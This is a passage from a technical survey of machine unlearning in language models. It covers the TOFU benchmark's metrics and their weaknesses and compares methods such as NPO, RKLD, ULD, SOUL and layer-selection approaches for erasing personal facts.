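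In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) decided in advance where a model would store its facts. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on text about a group could change only the 5% of eligible weights randomly assigned to that group. They chose three groups to be forgotten and three to be kept, so they knew which weights an unlearning method should change.

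Their precision score is 1 if a method changes exactly those weights and 0.5 if it changes weights indiscriminately. On email addresses in the smaller model, none of the three existing methods did much better than 0.5. SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimisation, scored highest, at 0.515, but still suppressed direct answers very well. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, produced the least forgetting.

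Boglioni and colleagues then used a simple method, gradient ascent with training on the retain set, and specified which weights it should change. Its precision was 0.915. It made the model forget slightly more than SimNPO did, with less damage to the model's other abilities. After a little further fine-tuning, the model also leaked the fewest email addresses. For numerical details such as phone numbers, SimNPO was equally resistant to the fine-tuning.

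This is the best evidence so far that location matters for deletion, and it is compatible with Hase and colleagues' result. A method can change a model's answers by editing weights almost anywhere in the model, but erasing the underlying knowledge seems to be easier in the weights that store it. The experiment also shows that current methods don't find those weights. It can't show that ordinary models store knowledge in particular weights, since normal training lets every document affect all of them. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that developers confine sensitive data to chosen weights from the start. SISA and FlexOlmo do something similar with separate models or modules.

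### Choosing layers by their effect

Several methods from 2026 select whole layers to update, with no claim about exactly where a fact is stored. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats evidence about location as only one input to that choice. *FIT to Forget* (2026) repeats the selection for every deletion request. It switches off each layer in turn, measures how much the loss changes, and updates the 25% of layers with the largest changes (8 in a 32-layer model). Updating too few layers makes the forgotten material easier to recover, while updating all of them takes more computation and does more damage to the model.

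FOM-UL, from Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, also considers what the developer wants to keep. It scores layer ℓ by

$$\mathrm{Sig}(\ell)=\frac{\|\nabla_{\theta^{(\ell)}}\mathcal{L}_{forget}\|}{\|\nabla_{\theta^{(\ell)}}\mathcal{L}_{retain}\|+\varepsilon}$$

where the two norms measure how strongly the losses on the forget set and the retain set respond to that layer's weights, and ε prevents division by zero. A layer with gradients of 6 and 2 scores about 3, and one with gradients of 8 and 8 scores about 1. The second affects the forget set more, but changing it would do as much harm as good. FOM-UL starts with the highest-scoring layers and adds another only if the model still remembers too much.

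The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU's questions about world facts. Lower memorisation scores and higher utility scores are better, and the best privacy leakage score is zero.

| Method | Memorisation | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.80 | 8.80 | 2.90 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set, all layers | 4.24 | 4.88 | 2.07 |
| Gradient ascent, FOM-UL's layers | 2.96 | 2.92 | 2.42 |
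| LUNAR, which redirects activations | 1.28 | 4.10 | 2.06 |
| FOM-UL, full method | 1.24 | 1.96 | 2.90 |

Choosing layers clearly helped gradient ascent. The full method removed about as much as LUNAR but did better on utility and privacy leakage. It took 20 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with four hours for gradient ascent on every layer.

Ranjan and colleagues also hoped that larger changes to fewer layers would survive quantisation, the rounding of weights that makes a model smaller and easier to run. With rounding to the nearest 0.1, for example, a weight that unlearning moved from 0.52 to 0.54 still becomes 0.5, so the change is lost, while a move to 0.58 survives as 0.6. But rounding to 4 bits per weight roughly doubled FOM-UL's memorisation score, to 2.44. SURE, an earlier method combined with negative preference optimisation, scored 2.42, so FOM-UL had no advantage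 in forgetting at that precision, though it kept somewhat more utility (2.04 against 1.80).

Researchers have also returned to causal tracing to choose which layers to update. In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it to find a run of layers whose feed-forward parts contribute most to the right answers. They update only those parts, pushing the model's internal representation of the unwanted material away from its original state. They report nearly complete removal, with a utility loss of 3.1% on MUSE and 1.7% on WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge. KUDA also filters out updates that would disturb retained knowledge, so we can't tell from these figures alone how much of the gain comes from choosing the right layers.

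## What does the TOFU benchmark measure?

Maini and colleagues built TOFU around 200 invented authors whom no model could have read about before. The researchers therefore knew exactly which sentences had taught a model each fact, and could train a second model without those sentences for comparison. A developer who edits the Space Needle's location out of a model can't make this comparison, because nobody can find every sentence about the tower in the training data. The researchers had in mind a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants a company to remove her details from its model.

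### The invented authors

GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each author, 4,000 in all. In a trial run with a simple prompt, the authors it invented were too similar. Most were born between 1970 and 1980 and wrote in a "magical" style, and their book titles often used the words "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". Another language model might have the same tendencies and guess some of the answers. So for the final version, the researchers fixed each author's birthplace, gender, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the book titles from a list of real books.

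The researchers fine-tuned two models on all 4,000 question-answer pairs: Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, a smaller model from Microsoft. Afterwards, Llama-2-7B's answers reproduced 98% of the wording of the correct answers, as measured by ROUGE-L recall, and Phi-1.5's reproduced 87%. Before fine-tuning, when neither model knew anything about the authors, the figures were already 36% and 44%, probably because an answer can match much of the wording by repeating the question.

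The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. For each version, the researchers also fine-tuned a model on the remaining authors only. This is the retrained model, which TOFU calls the retain model. An unlearning method must use computation in proportion to the number of questions to forget, so it can't train on all the other authors again.

TOFU tests each model on four sets of questions, which run from the material to be forgotten to subjects far from it.

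- **Forget set.** 40, 200 or 400 questions about the authors to forget.
- **Retain set.** Questions about the other invented authors.
- **Real authors.** Questions about writers who exist.
- **World facts.** Questions of general knowledge.

### Model utility and the truth ratio

TOFU scores model utility with three measures on each of the last three sets, which gives nine numbers. One measure is ROUGE-L recall. Another is the probability of the right answer, adjusted for length on the retain set and compared with the other choices on the last two sets. The third comes from the truth ratio, explained below. All nine numbers run from 0 to 1, and utility is their harmonic mean:

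$$U=\frac{9}{\sum_{i=1}^{9}1/m_i}$$

If eight of the numbers are 0.9 and one is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.81, but the harmonic mean is 0.48. A model therefore can't make up for a complete failure on one measure by doing well on the rest.

The truth ratio shows whether a model still gives the right answer a higher probability than wrong ones. For example, the right answer to a question about Carmen Montenegro's main genre is historical fiction. Training may have inflated the probability of the exact sentence the model saw, so the test uses a paraphrase, ã. It also uses five false versions written by GPT-4, â₁ to â₅, one of which gives her genre as romance.

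$$R_{truth}=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here q is the question and |a| is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into an average per token, so long answers don't score lower just for being long. If the false answers average 0.15 and the paraphrase gets 0.60, the truth ratio is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. The ratio is closer to 1 when the model assigns similar probabilities to the false answers and the paraphrase. The utility score uses 1 minus the ratio, or zero if the ratio is above 1.

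### Forget quality

Even a retain model won't have a truth ratio of exactly 1 on every question, since some false answers sound more likely than others. Forget quality therefore uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the unlearned model's distribution of truth ratios on the forget set with the retain model's.

1. The program calculates the truth ratio of every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retain model.
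2. For every value t, it calculates the share of questions with a ratio of t or less in each model.
3. It takes the largest difference between the two shares, D. If 70% of the unlearned model's ratios are at or below 0.8, compared with 50% of the retain model's, and no other value of t gives a larger difference, D is 0.2.
4. It converts D into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

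Forget quality is the test's p-value, so higher is better, and 0.05 is the usual threshold. The test compares the unlearned model with a retain model. Lizzo and Heck describe it as a comparison with the original model, but a high score would then mean that the model had forgotten nothing. When Maini and colleagues compared retain models with each other on forgotten questions, the p-values were between 0.77 and 0.99.

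TOFU uses the truth ratio rather than plain probability because two models retrained with different random seeds can give the same answer different probabilities. Its test also needs only one retain model, while a more thorough test, proposed for a competition in 2023, required more than 500 copies of a model.

### Four baselines and their results

Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods. In the table, L is the average loss, F is the forget set, and R is a sample of the retain set.

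| Method | Loss to minimise | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −L(F) | Make the right answers about forgotten authors less likely |
| Gradient difference | −L(F) + L(R) | Do the same while still training on other authors |
| KL minimisation | −L(F) + KL(original ‖ current) on R | Do the same while keeping predictions about other authors close to the original model's |
| Preference optimisation | L(F with refusals) + L(R) | Answer questions about forgotten authors with "I don't know" |

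The name of the last method, preference optimisation, is misleading, because the method is ordinary refusal training with 100 versions of "I don't know". The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation, which inspired the method, but found it unstable.

None of the four methods produced a model that was both useful and hard to tell from the retain model. On the 1% set, the models kept their utility but failed to forget. No p-value was above 0.01 for Llama-2-7B or 0.001 for Phi-1.5, and doubling the training of Phi-1.5 to ten passes didn't raise any method's p-value to 0.05. Several models reached high forget quality on the 5% set, but all the methods severely reduced utility on the larger sets. Some models produced gibberish after only two passes. One Llama-2-7B model, when asked about the future plans of an author called Raven Marais, wrote about a "Marais Marauders series" and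 then repeated the word "running".

The methods may have failed on the 1% set partly because they ran for only about six updates, which is five passes through 40 questions in batches of 32.

Methods that also used the retain set did better than gradient ascent alone. But under gradient difference and preference optimisation, utility first fell and forget quality rose, then both changes partly reversed, so the result depended on when training stopped.

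### Knowledge entanglement

Unlearning did the most damage to other knowledge close to the forgotten material. As gradient difference made Llama-2-7B forget ten authors, ROUGE-L recall dropped sharply on both the forget set and the retain set. It dropped less for real authors and hardly changed for world facts. Maini and colleagues call this knowledge entanglement, meaning that making a model forget one thing also makes it forget related things. The method kept training on the retain set, but each pass used only about 200 of the set's 3,800 questions, and recall there still fell.

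The TOFU paper argues that forgetting one author is hard because machine learning is designed to generalise, while the model must change its answers about that person and nobody else. Unlearning invented biographies could therefore lead a model to give wrong answers about real people such as Barack Obama.

Retain-set scores can also miss entanglement, because each question concerns only one author. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, paired a question about a forgotten author with one about a retained author in the same prompt. A retrained model invented an answer to the first and got the second right. The model trained with preference optimisation did well on questions about retained authors alone, but tended to refuse paired prompts entirely. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect questions about forgotten authors, usually failed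 in the same way, though in one example it let the prompt through and the model named both authors. Gradient ascent did about as well on paired questions as on single ones, but its scores on single questions were already lower.

The original training may affect how entangled the knowledge is. *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2025) reports that standard unlearning methods did less damage to retained knowledge when models had been trained long after they fitted their data, until they suddenly began to generalise much better. This took five to six times as much training, and most of the experiments used image classifiers, so Liang and Li present it as a way to understand entanglement and don't recommend it in practice.

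### The p-value depends on the size of the forget set

With n questions in the forget set, the p-value is approximately

$$p\approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

as *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) sets out. The same difference of 0.2 therefore gives a p-value of 0.40 with 40 questions, 0.0007 with 200 and 0.0000002 with 400. To pass at 0.05, a model can differ from the retain model by up to about 0.30 on the smallest set but only 0.10 on the largest.

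Maini and colleagues' checks on Llama-2-7B show how much this matters. The table gives the p-values from comparing the retain model with three models that had not gone through unlearning.

| Model | 40 questions | 200 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on all the authors | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Never fine-tuned on TOFU | 0.165 | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| Random weights | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

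In the first row, the formula implies that the underlying difference shrinks from about 0.45 to 0.33 from left to right, even though the p-value falls by more than 15 orders of magnitude. A reader who saw only the p-values would think the difference had grown.

The second row is more troubling because this model had never read about the authors, yet it fails the test on the two larger sets. Maini and colleagues say that the test can't distinguish it from the retain models, but at the usual threshold that is true only for the smallest set. The retain model had learned from the other biographies what TOFU's answers look like, and the test probably picks up that difference. A low p-value shows that two models differ, but not that one remembers anything, and a high one may only mean that the test had too little data to find a difference, especially with 40 questions. Reporting D as well would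 help with both problems.

### Can a model pass by producing nonsense?

Maini and colleagues warn that a model that writes gibberish may give right and wrong answers similarly low probabilities, and so match the retain model's truth ratios. They say a model with random weights could do the same, although the one they tested failed badly. Some models wrecked by gradient ascent did come very close to the retain model in forget quality. Maini and colleagues respond that such models have very low utility, so forget quality and utility together can identify them.

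The utility score doesn't include the forget set, so it detects nonsense only if the model also produces it elsewhere. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) unlearned 20 authors from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the inverted hinge loss, which trains a model towards its next-best guess. The model scored close to ideal on both forget quality and utility, even though it answered "the the the the" when asked what a forgotten author's father did for a living.

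Forget quality can also miss the opposite failure, incomplete forgetting. After gradient ascent on the 1% set, the score improved from −20.73 to −5.03 on a logarithmic scale where 0 is best, but the model still recited answers about an author it was supposed to forget word for word. When Cho and colleagues replaced the paraphrases in the test with the original answers, the score fell to −31.05. Testing with paraphrases is reasonable, but a deletion test should also catch exact recitation, the most obvious sign that forgetting failed.

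Their proposed measure, FADE, compares the answers the models would actually give. It samples 100 answers to each question from the unlearned model and 100 from the retain model, and adds up the KL divergences in both directions. Retain models make similar guesses. Asked about the same father, three of them gave "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" a probability of about 15%, 41% and 18%. None of five unlearned models gave it a probability above about one in a billion. On FADE, every method differed from the retain model by much more than two retain models differed from each other, and the difference for gradient ascent grew the longer it ran.

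FADE is closer to the formal definition of unlearning than forget quality is, but it also penalises plain refusals, even though many developers would prefer a refusal.

### Is fine-tuned knowledge easier to forget?

A model learns about TOFU's fictitious authors only during a short fine-tuning run, whereas it usually learns a real person's details during pretraining. Maini and colleagues accepted this limitation because it reduces the compute needed to train retain models. But it may make forgetting look easier than it is, since unlearning could simply undo the fine-tuning.

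Two direct comparisons support this concern. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on facts about invented people, then used five methods to remove its knowledge of either those people or celebrities it already knew. Knowledge of the invented people was more fragile. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that, in models that handle images as well as text, knowledge of made-up faces and landmarks collapsed much faster than knowledge of real ones.

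In both comparisons, though, the pretrained knowledge was about celebrities or real landmarks, which probably appear in many documents. Some of the difference may come from this repetition rather than from the stage of training. TOFU is meant to represent people mentioned only once, and neither comparison included pretrained knowledge of that kind.

Models trained on TOFU also learn each fact in only one wording. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) found that a Llama-2-7B model trained this way assigned an average probability of 0.99 to answers in the trained wording, but only 0.12 to unseen paraphrases. Some of this gap is expected because a long answer can be worded in many ways, but it suggests that the model had mostly memorised sentences. Across their experiments, unlearning worked better when the model had learned each fact in several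 wordings. TOFU's use of a single wording may therefore make some aspects of forgetting harder, even if fine-tuned knowledge is easier to remove overall.

The fine-tuning can also weaken a model before unlearning begins. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compares how well models follow instructions before and after training on TOFU, and warns of this effect. The problem is smaller when researchers compare the unlearned model's utility with the retain model's, since the retain model had nearly the same fine-tuning.

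### Questions the benchmark doesn't ask

TOFU tests forgetting with the same questions the model trained on, and every question-answer pair contains the author's name. Thaker and colleagues built a filter that searches each question and answer for the names of forgotten authors and, if it finds one, replaces the reply with an apology. It blocked all the questions in the 1% and 5% forget sets, 99.7% of those in the 10% set, and none in the retain set. The filter doesn't meet TOFU's real standard, since a retain model wouldn't apologise, and it leaves the truth ratio undefined. But it shows that a method needs to learn little more than the forgotten authors' names to separate TOFU's forget set from everything else.

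The benchmark also relies on direct questions. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, argue for questions that need several steps of reasoning, because an unlearned model may fail to give Tom Cruise's nationality but still name the continent his country is on. They rate TOFU's coverage of such questions as limited. *K-Bench* (2026) makes a similar criticism, but overstates the problem when it adds that a model that refuses to answer gets a high forget-quality score. The score depends on the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers, regardless of what it writes, and refusal training failed the forget-quality test on the 1% set.

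### Repairs and current use

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which three of TOFU's creators helped write, is TOFU's successor and now the benchmark's official home. It replaced the training questions with paraphrases and added new invented authors, whom no model has trained on, for privacy tests. It also supplied Llama 3 models in three sizes, because users had trouble with the original two models.

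They also redefined the truth ratio as the probability of the right answer divided by the sum of the probabilities of the right and wrong answers. With the earlier figures, this gives 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.8 instead of 0.25. A high value now means that the model remembers.

To find out which measures are reliable, Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models that had learned the forget set's facts in various forms and 30 that had not. They then checked how well 12 measures, which did not include forget quality, could tell the two groups apart. The new truth ratio was best at this, with an AUC of 0.95 (chance is 0.5). It also held up well when they compressed the models, but was much less reliable when they retrained the models on the forgotten material. The best measure overall was extraction strength, which measures how much of the start of an answer a model needs to complete the rest.

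Combining the measures into a single ranking is also difficult. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods by an average of forgetting, privacy and utility. The retain model itself scored only 0.58 out of 1 on this average. Its forgetting score was 0.31, because it could still guess some answers, while gradient difference scored 0.97 by forgetting far too much. Gradient difference still came last, because its behaviour was so unlike the retain model's that its privacy score was almost zero. Other ways of combining the same results produced quite different rankings, and Dorna and colleagues don't claim to know which is right.

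In another paper from 2025, *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, three of TOFU's creators and their colleagues argue that tests can overstate or understate how well unlearning worked. Some tests give the model new information, which makes successful unlearning look like failure. The researchers recommend tests that give the model as little new information as possible and suit the task it will perform.

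TOFU remains a standard test. Thaker and colleagues found that 31% of 72 unlearning papers from 2024 used TOFU or WMDP, and *SoK* lists offshoots such as R-TOFU, which tests reasoning. But papers now run and score TOFU in different ways. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) still used the two original models and the p-value, while *Learning What to Forget* (2026) used Llama 3 models and added paraphrased tests. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) used the redefined truth ratio and had a language model judge the answers. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) turned the benchmark into a series of deletion requests and calculated the p-value after the last one. Scores from these papers aren't comparable unless the model, the forget set and the definition of the measure all match.

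## How can a model forget without losing its other abilities?

Gradient ascent often ruins a model because its updates stay just as strong after the model has forgotten an answer. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), introduced in 2024, shrinks these updates as the model forgets, and most later work on unlearning losses uses it as a baseline.

### Dropping the preferred answer

NPO comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which each question x has a better answer y_w and a worse one y_l. The loss is

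$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer, π_ref is the original model's probability, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). The loss falls as the better answer becomes more likely than it was originally and the worse one less likely. The setting β, a positive number, controls how quickly the training loses interest in answers it has already dealt with.

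A forget set contains only answers to avoid. *Negative Preference Optimization* therefore deletes the term for the better answer. Writing r for the ratio π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and doubling the loss for a reason explained below, this leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\sigma(-\beta\ln r)\big]=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln(1+r^{\beta})\big]$$

This loss can approach zero but never go below it, whereas the loss in gradient ascent has no floor. Its gradient is

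$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{NPO}=\mathbb{E}\big[W\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad W=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

Without W, this would be the gradient used in gradient ascent. At the start the two models are the same, so r = 1 and W = 1. W shrinks as the answer becomes less likely than it was under the original model.

| Probability of the answer, relative to the original | W, β = 1 | W, β = 0.1 | Gradient ascent |
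|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.002 | 0.67 | 1 |

The weight falls faster than it appears to in the last NPO column, because r compares the probabilities of whole answers. These are products over many tokens, so r shrinks quickly when each token becomes less likely. If every token in a 20-token answer becomes half as likely, r is about one in a million, and with β = 0.1 the weight is 0.4. If every token becomes a tenth as likely, the weight is 0.02.

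A smaller β makes the push fade later. When r is 1/1,000, W is 0.67 with β = 0.1 and 0.97 with β = 0.01. As β goes to zero, r^β goes to 1 for any r, so W goes to 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. The NPO loss also approaches the gradient ascent loss, apart from constants. For small β, r^β is about 1 + β ln r, which makes the loss about (2/β) ln 2 + ln r. The first term is a constant, and ln r is the gradient ascent loss minus another constant. The factor of 2 in the NPO loss gives ln r a coefficient of 1 instead of 1/2, so the two losses have the same scale.

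The researchers proved that NPO's drift slows down in the simple two-class model where gradient ascent moves the weights away at a steady rate. If the examples to forget are few and nearly unrelated, the distance from the starting weights after t steps grows roughly like ln(1 + t), so going from a thousand steps to a million doubles it. NPO still has no natural stopping point. A language model doesn't meet the proof's assumptions, so the experiments are better evidence that NPO avoids collapse.

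### NPO on TOFU

The experiments trained Llama-2-7B-chat for ten passes through the forget set and measured forget quality, the p-value from a test comparing the resulting model with the retain model. On the 1% set, three versions of NPO had almost perfect forget quality. On the 5% set, only versions of NPO scored above 0.05. On the 10% set, NPO with further training on the retain set was the only method that both scored above 0.05 and kept most of the model's utility.

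These are each method's best scores, taken from the pass where forget quality peaked. A developer without a retain model couldn't find that peak. Missing it matters less for NPO, whose forget quality levelled off, than for gradient ascent, whose forget quality peaked at the sixth update on the 1% set and then got much worse.

Training on the retain set helped with forgetting too. On the 10% set, raising the retain set's weight from 0 to 2 improved both utility and forget quality, perhaps because the retain training preserved the form of TOFU's answers while NPO removed the facts. A weight of 5 lowered forget quality again. The best results came with a moderate, stable KL divergence from the original model on the forget set, which is evidence against EUL's approach of rewarding the model for making that divergence as large as possible.

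NPO with retain training also passed when the researchers made the model forget 20% and 30% of the authors. At 50% it failed, with a forget quality of about 0.001, but it passed with a retain weight of 5 and a utility above 0.55. At 90% it did the same with a weight of 12. For all these larger sets, the researchers measured forgetting only on the 400 questions of the standard 10% set. Forgetting 90% is a useful test of stability, but on TOFU it would be quicker to fine-tune a fresh model on the remaining 20 authors.

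### RKLD: copying a teacher that has lost the answer

NPO lowers the probability of the old answer without specifying which answers should replace it. *RKLD* (Wang, Zi and colleagues, 2024) gives the model a full set of target probabilities.

1. They train a copy of the model further on the forget set, which raises the logits of the tokens to be forgotten.
2. They build a "teacher" by taking the original logits and subtracting eight times any increase. Eldan and Russinovich used the same formula for their Harry Potter labels, but kept only the top token.
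3. They train the original model, the "student", to match the teacher's probabilities on the forget set.

The third step minimises the reverse KL divergence, which measures from the student to the teacher:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{tea})=\sum_v\pi_\theta(v)\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{tea}(v)}$$

Each token v is weighted by the student's probability for it, so the penalty is large when the student assigns a high probability to a token that the teacher gives almost none. Suppose the teacher gives "Karachi" a probability of 0.0001 as Hina Ameen's birthplace, and the student gives it 0.1. If all other answers are treated as one outcome, the divergence is 0.10 in the usual direction, from teacher to student, and 0.60 in the reverse direction.

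The direction of the KL divergence mattered a great deal. On the 10% set, forget quality was 0.52 with reverse KL and 0.00000001 with the usual forward KL. The right answers still had an average probability of 0.26 with forward KL, compared with 0.04 with reverse KL. RKLD also did little damage to the model's other abilities. After it forgot the 10% set, the model averaged 57.3% on seven general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the original Llama 2 and 55.7% after NPO.

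When Wang and colleagues had models complete a sentence about where Ameen was born, the model trained to say "I don't know" still ranked Karachi first, and the NPO model ranked it second. The RKLD model's top five answers were all other Pakistani cities, which Wang and colleagues count as the best result. But Karachi is Pakistan's largest city, and a model that had never read about Ameen might well have guessed it, so its absence from the top five could be a sign of the deletion.

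### ULD: subtracting a model that remembers

*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* leaves the original model alone and trains a small helper to do the opposite of unlearning. The helper learns the forget set and learns to give every token the same probability on everything else. When the combined system answers a question, it subtracts the helper's logits from the original's:

$$l_{new}=l_{original}-\alpha\,l_{helper}$$

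Suppose the original model gives "Karachi" a logit of 10 and "Lahore" 7, while the helper gives them 8 and 1. With α = 0.5, subtracting half of the helper's logits leaves 6 and 6.5, so "Lahore" becomes the more likely token. On a question about another author, the helper should give every token the same logit, so that the subtraction leaves the original model's probabilities unchanged.

The method, called ULD (unlearning from logit difference), avoids two problems. The helper's training minimises an ordinary loss, which has a lower bound, and the retain set doesn't have to represent everything the model knows, because a helper that never learned a fact has little to subtract. The helper consists of the first 8 of Llama 2's 32 layers with a LoRA adapter of about 20 million trainable numbers, which made each pass more than three times as fast as with NPO.

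The table shows TOFU scores for Llama-2-7B-chat, whose utility before unlearning was 0.62. The ULD scores come from its own paper, and the others come from Wang and colleagues.

| Method | Forget quality, 1% / 5% / 10% | Utility, 1% / 5% / 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.0001 | 0.51 / 0.22 / 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.58 / 0.63 / 0.10 | 0.51 / 0.34 / 0.26 |
| NPO + retain set | 0.58 / 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.49 / 0.50 |
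| RKLD | 0.97 / 0.79 / 0.52 | 0.59 / 0.56 / 0.55 |
| RKLD + KL penalty on retain set | 0.74 / 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.63 / 0.61 / 0.58 |
| ULD | 0.99 / 0.73 / 0.48 | 0.62 / 0.62 / 0.62 |

Any forget-quality score above 0.05 passes, so the differences in utility are more informative. With NPO alone, the model avoided total collapse but still lost more than half its utility when forgetting the 10% set. Wang and colleagues write that only RKLD passed on that set without using retained data, but by their own figures NPO narrowly passed too.

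On the 10% set, the overlap between ULD's answers about retained authors and the correct ones fell from 98.2% to 85.9%. The combined utility score doesn't show this drop, so the claim that ULD loses no utility at all needs a qualification. ULD also depends heavily on extra training data. Without paraphrases of the forget set and deliberately wrong versions of its answers, forget quality on the 10% set fell to 0.0000001. Giving the same extra data to NPO with a KL penalty made that method worse, so the data alone doesn't explain ULD's success.

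The helper has to run alongside the original model, whose weights still contain what it was meant to forget. Anyone with access to those weights can run the model without the helper. The subtraction also doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. In one of the paper's examples of successful forgetting, the system said that Isaac Newton was a fictional character.

### SOUL: changing the size of each step

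Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SOUL*, keep the existing losses and change how training uses the gradient. Their starting point is an older estimate of the weights that retraining would produce:

$$\theta_{retrained}\approx\theta_{original}+H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{forget}$$

H, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how the gradient itself changes as the weights move. For a model with 7 billion weights it has 7 billion rows and columns, far too many to compute, and the estimate is poor when a single step has to do everything. SOUL instead takes many small steps with Sophia, an optimiser that estimates only the Hessian's diagonal, one number h per weight:

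$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{m}{\max(\gamma h,\varepsilon)},\,1\right)$$

Here m is a running average of the gradient, η is the learning rate, and γ and ε are settings. Clipping keeps the fraction between −1 and 1. With γ = 1, two weights might both have m = 0.1, but the first has a curvature h of 0.01 and the second has a curvature of 1. The first weight's fraction is 10, which is clipped to 1, and the second's is 0.1, so the first weight moves ten times as far. On the forget set, the method reverses the sign of the update to raise the loss.

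With gradient difference on TOFU's 10% set, this cut accuracy on forgotten questions from 72.8% to 10.3%, while accuracy on retained questions fell from 76.5% to 72.3%. It made much less difference with NPO. Accuracy on forgotten questions stayed at 16.0%, and accuracy on questions about real authors rose from 85% to 89%.

Jia and colleagues report a perfect "forget quality" of 1.00 for several methods, but they measure it differently from TOFU. They test whether a model's truth ratios on the forget set differ from its own truth ratios on the retain set, and subtract the p-value from 1. A model can therefore score well by treating the forgotten questions differently, even if a retrained model wouldn't. Gradient difference with SOUL scored 1.00, yet when asked about a forgotten author's book, the model answered with a row of opening brackets. SOUL speeds up forgetting, but these scores don't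 show that it brings a model closer to a retrained one.

### What the fading weight gets right

In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined unlearning losses step by step, taking the dot product of the gradient of the unlearning loss and the gradient of the ordinary training loss on some set of data. A negative result means that the next unlearning step will make the model worse on that data, which developers want only on the forget set.

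For example, if the ordinary gradients are (2, 1) on the forget set and (1, 1) on retained data, gradient ascent moves against the first. Its scores are −5 on the forget set and −3 on retained data, so forgetting also harms performance on retained data. In the experiments on TOFU's 5% set, gradient ascent harmed performance on retained data about as much as it affected performance on the forget set, or more.

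NPO's weight fell quickly from 1 towards 0, and the harm was much smaller. This was partly because unlearning stopped early, but the weight also tended to be higher for examples that could be forgotten with little damage to other knowledge. Those examples often contributed less to forgetting, and in the middle of its range the weight was sometimes higher for examples that damaged other knowledge when forgotten. Every unlearning loss still did some harm overall, so the researchers recommend keeping a KL penalty on retained data.

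They also tried two finer weightings. Token-wise NPO calculates W separately for each token, so one forgotten name doesn't stop the training on the rest of the sentence. Weighted gradient ascent multiplies each token's gradient by a power of the token's current probability. With a power of 5, a token with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.59, and one with probability 0.5 gets 0.03. The table shows results on the 5% set with a KL penalty. Extraction strength is high when a model can complete an answer from a short part of its beginning. It should be low for forgotten authors and high for the others.

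| Method | Extraction, forgotten | Extraction, retained | Utility | TOFU forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Token-wise NPO | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |

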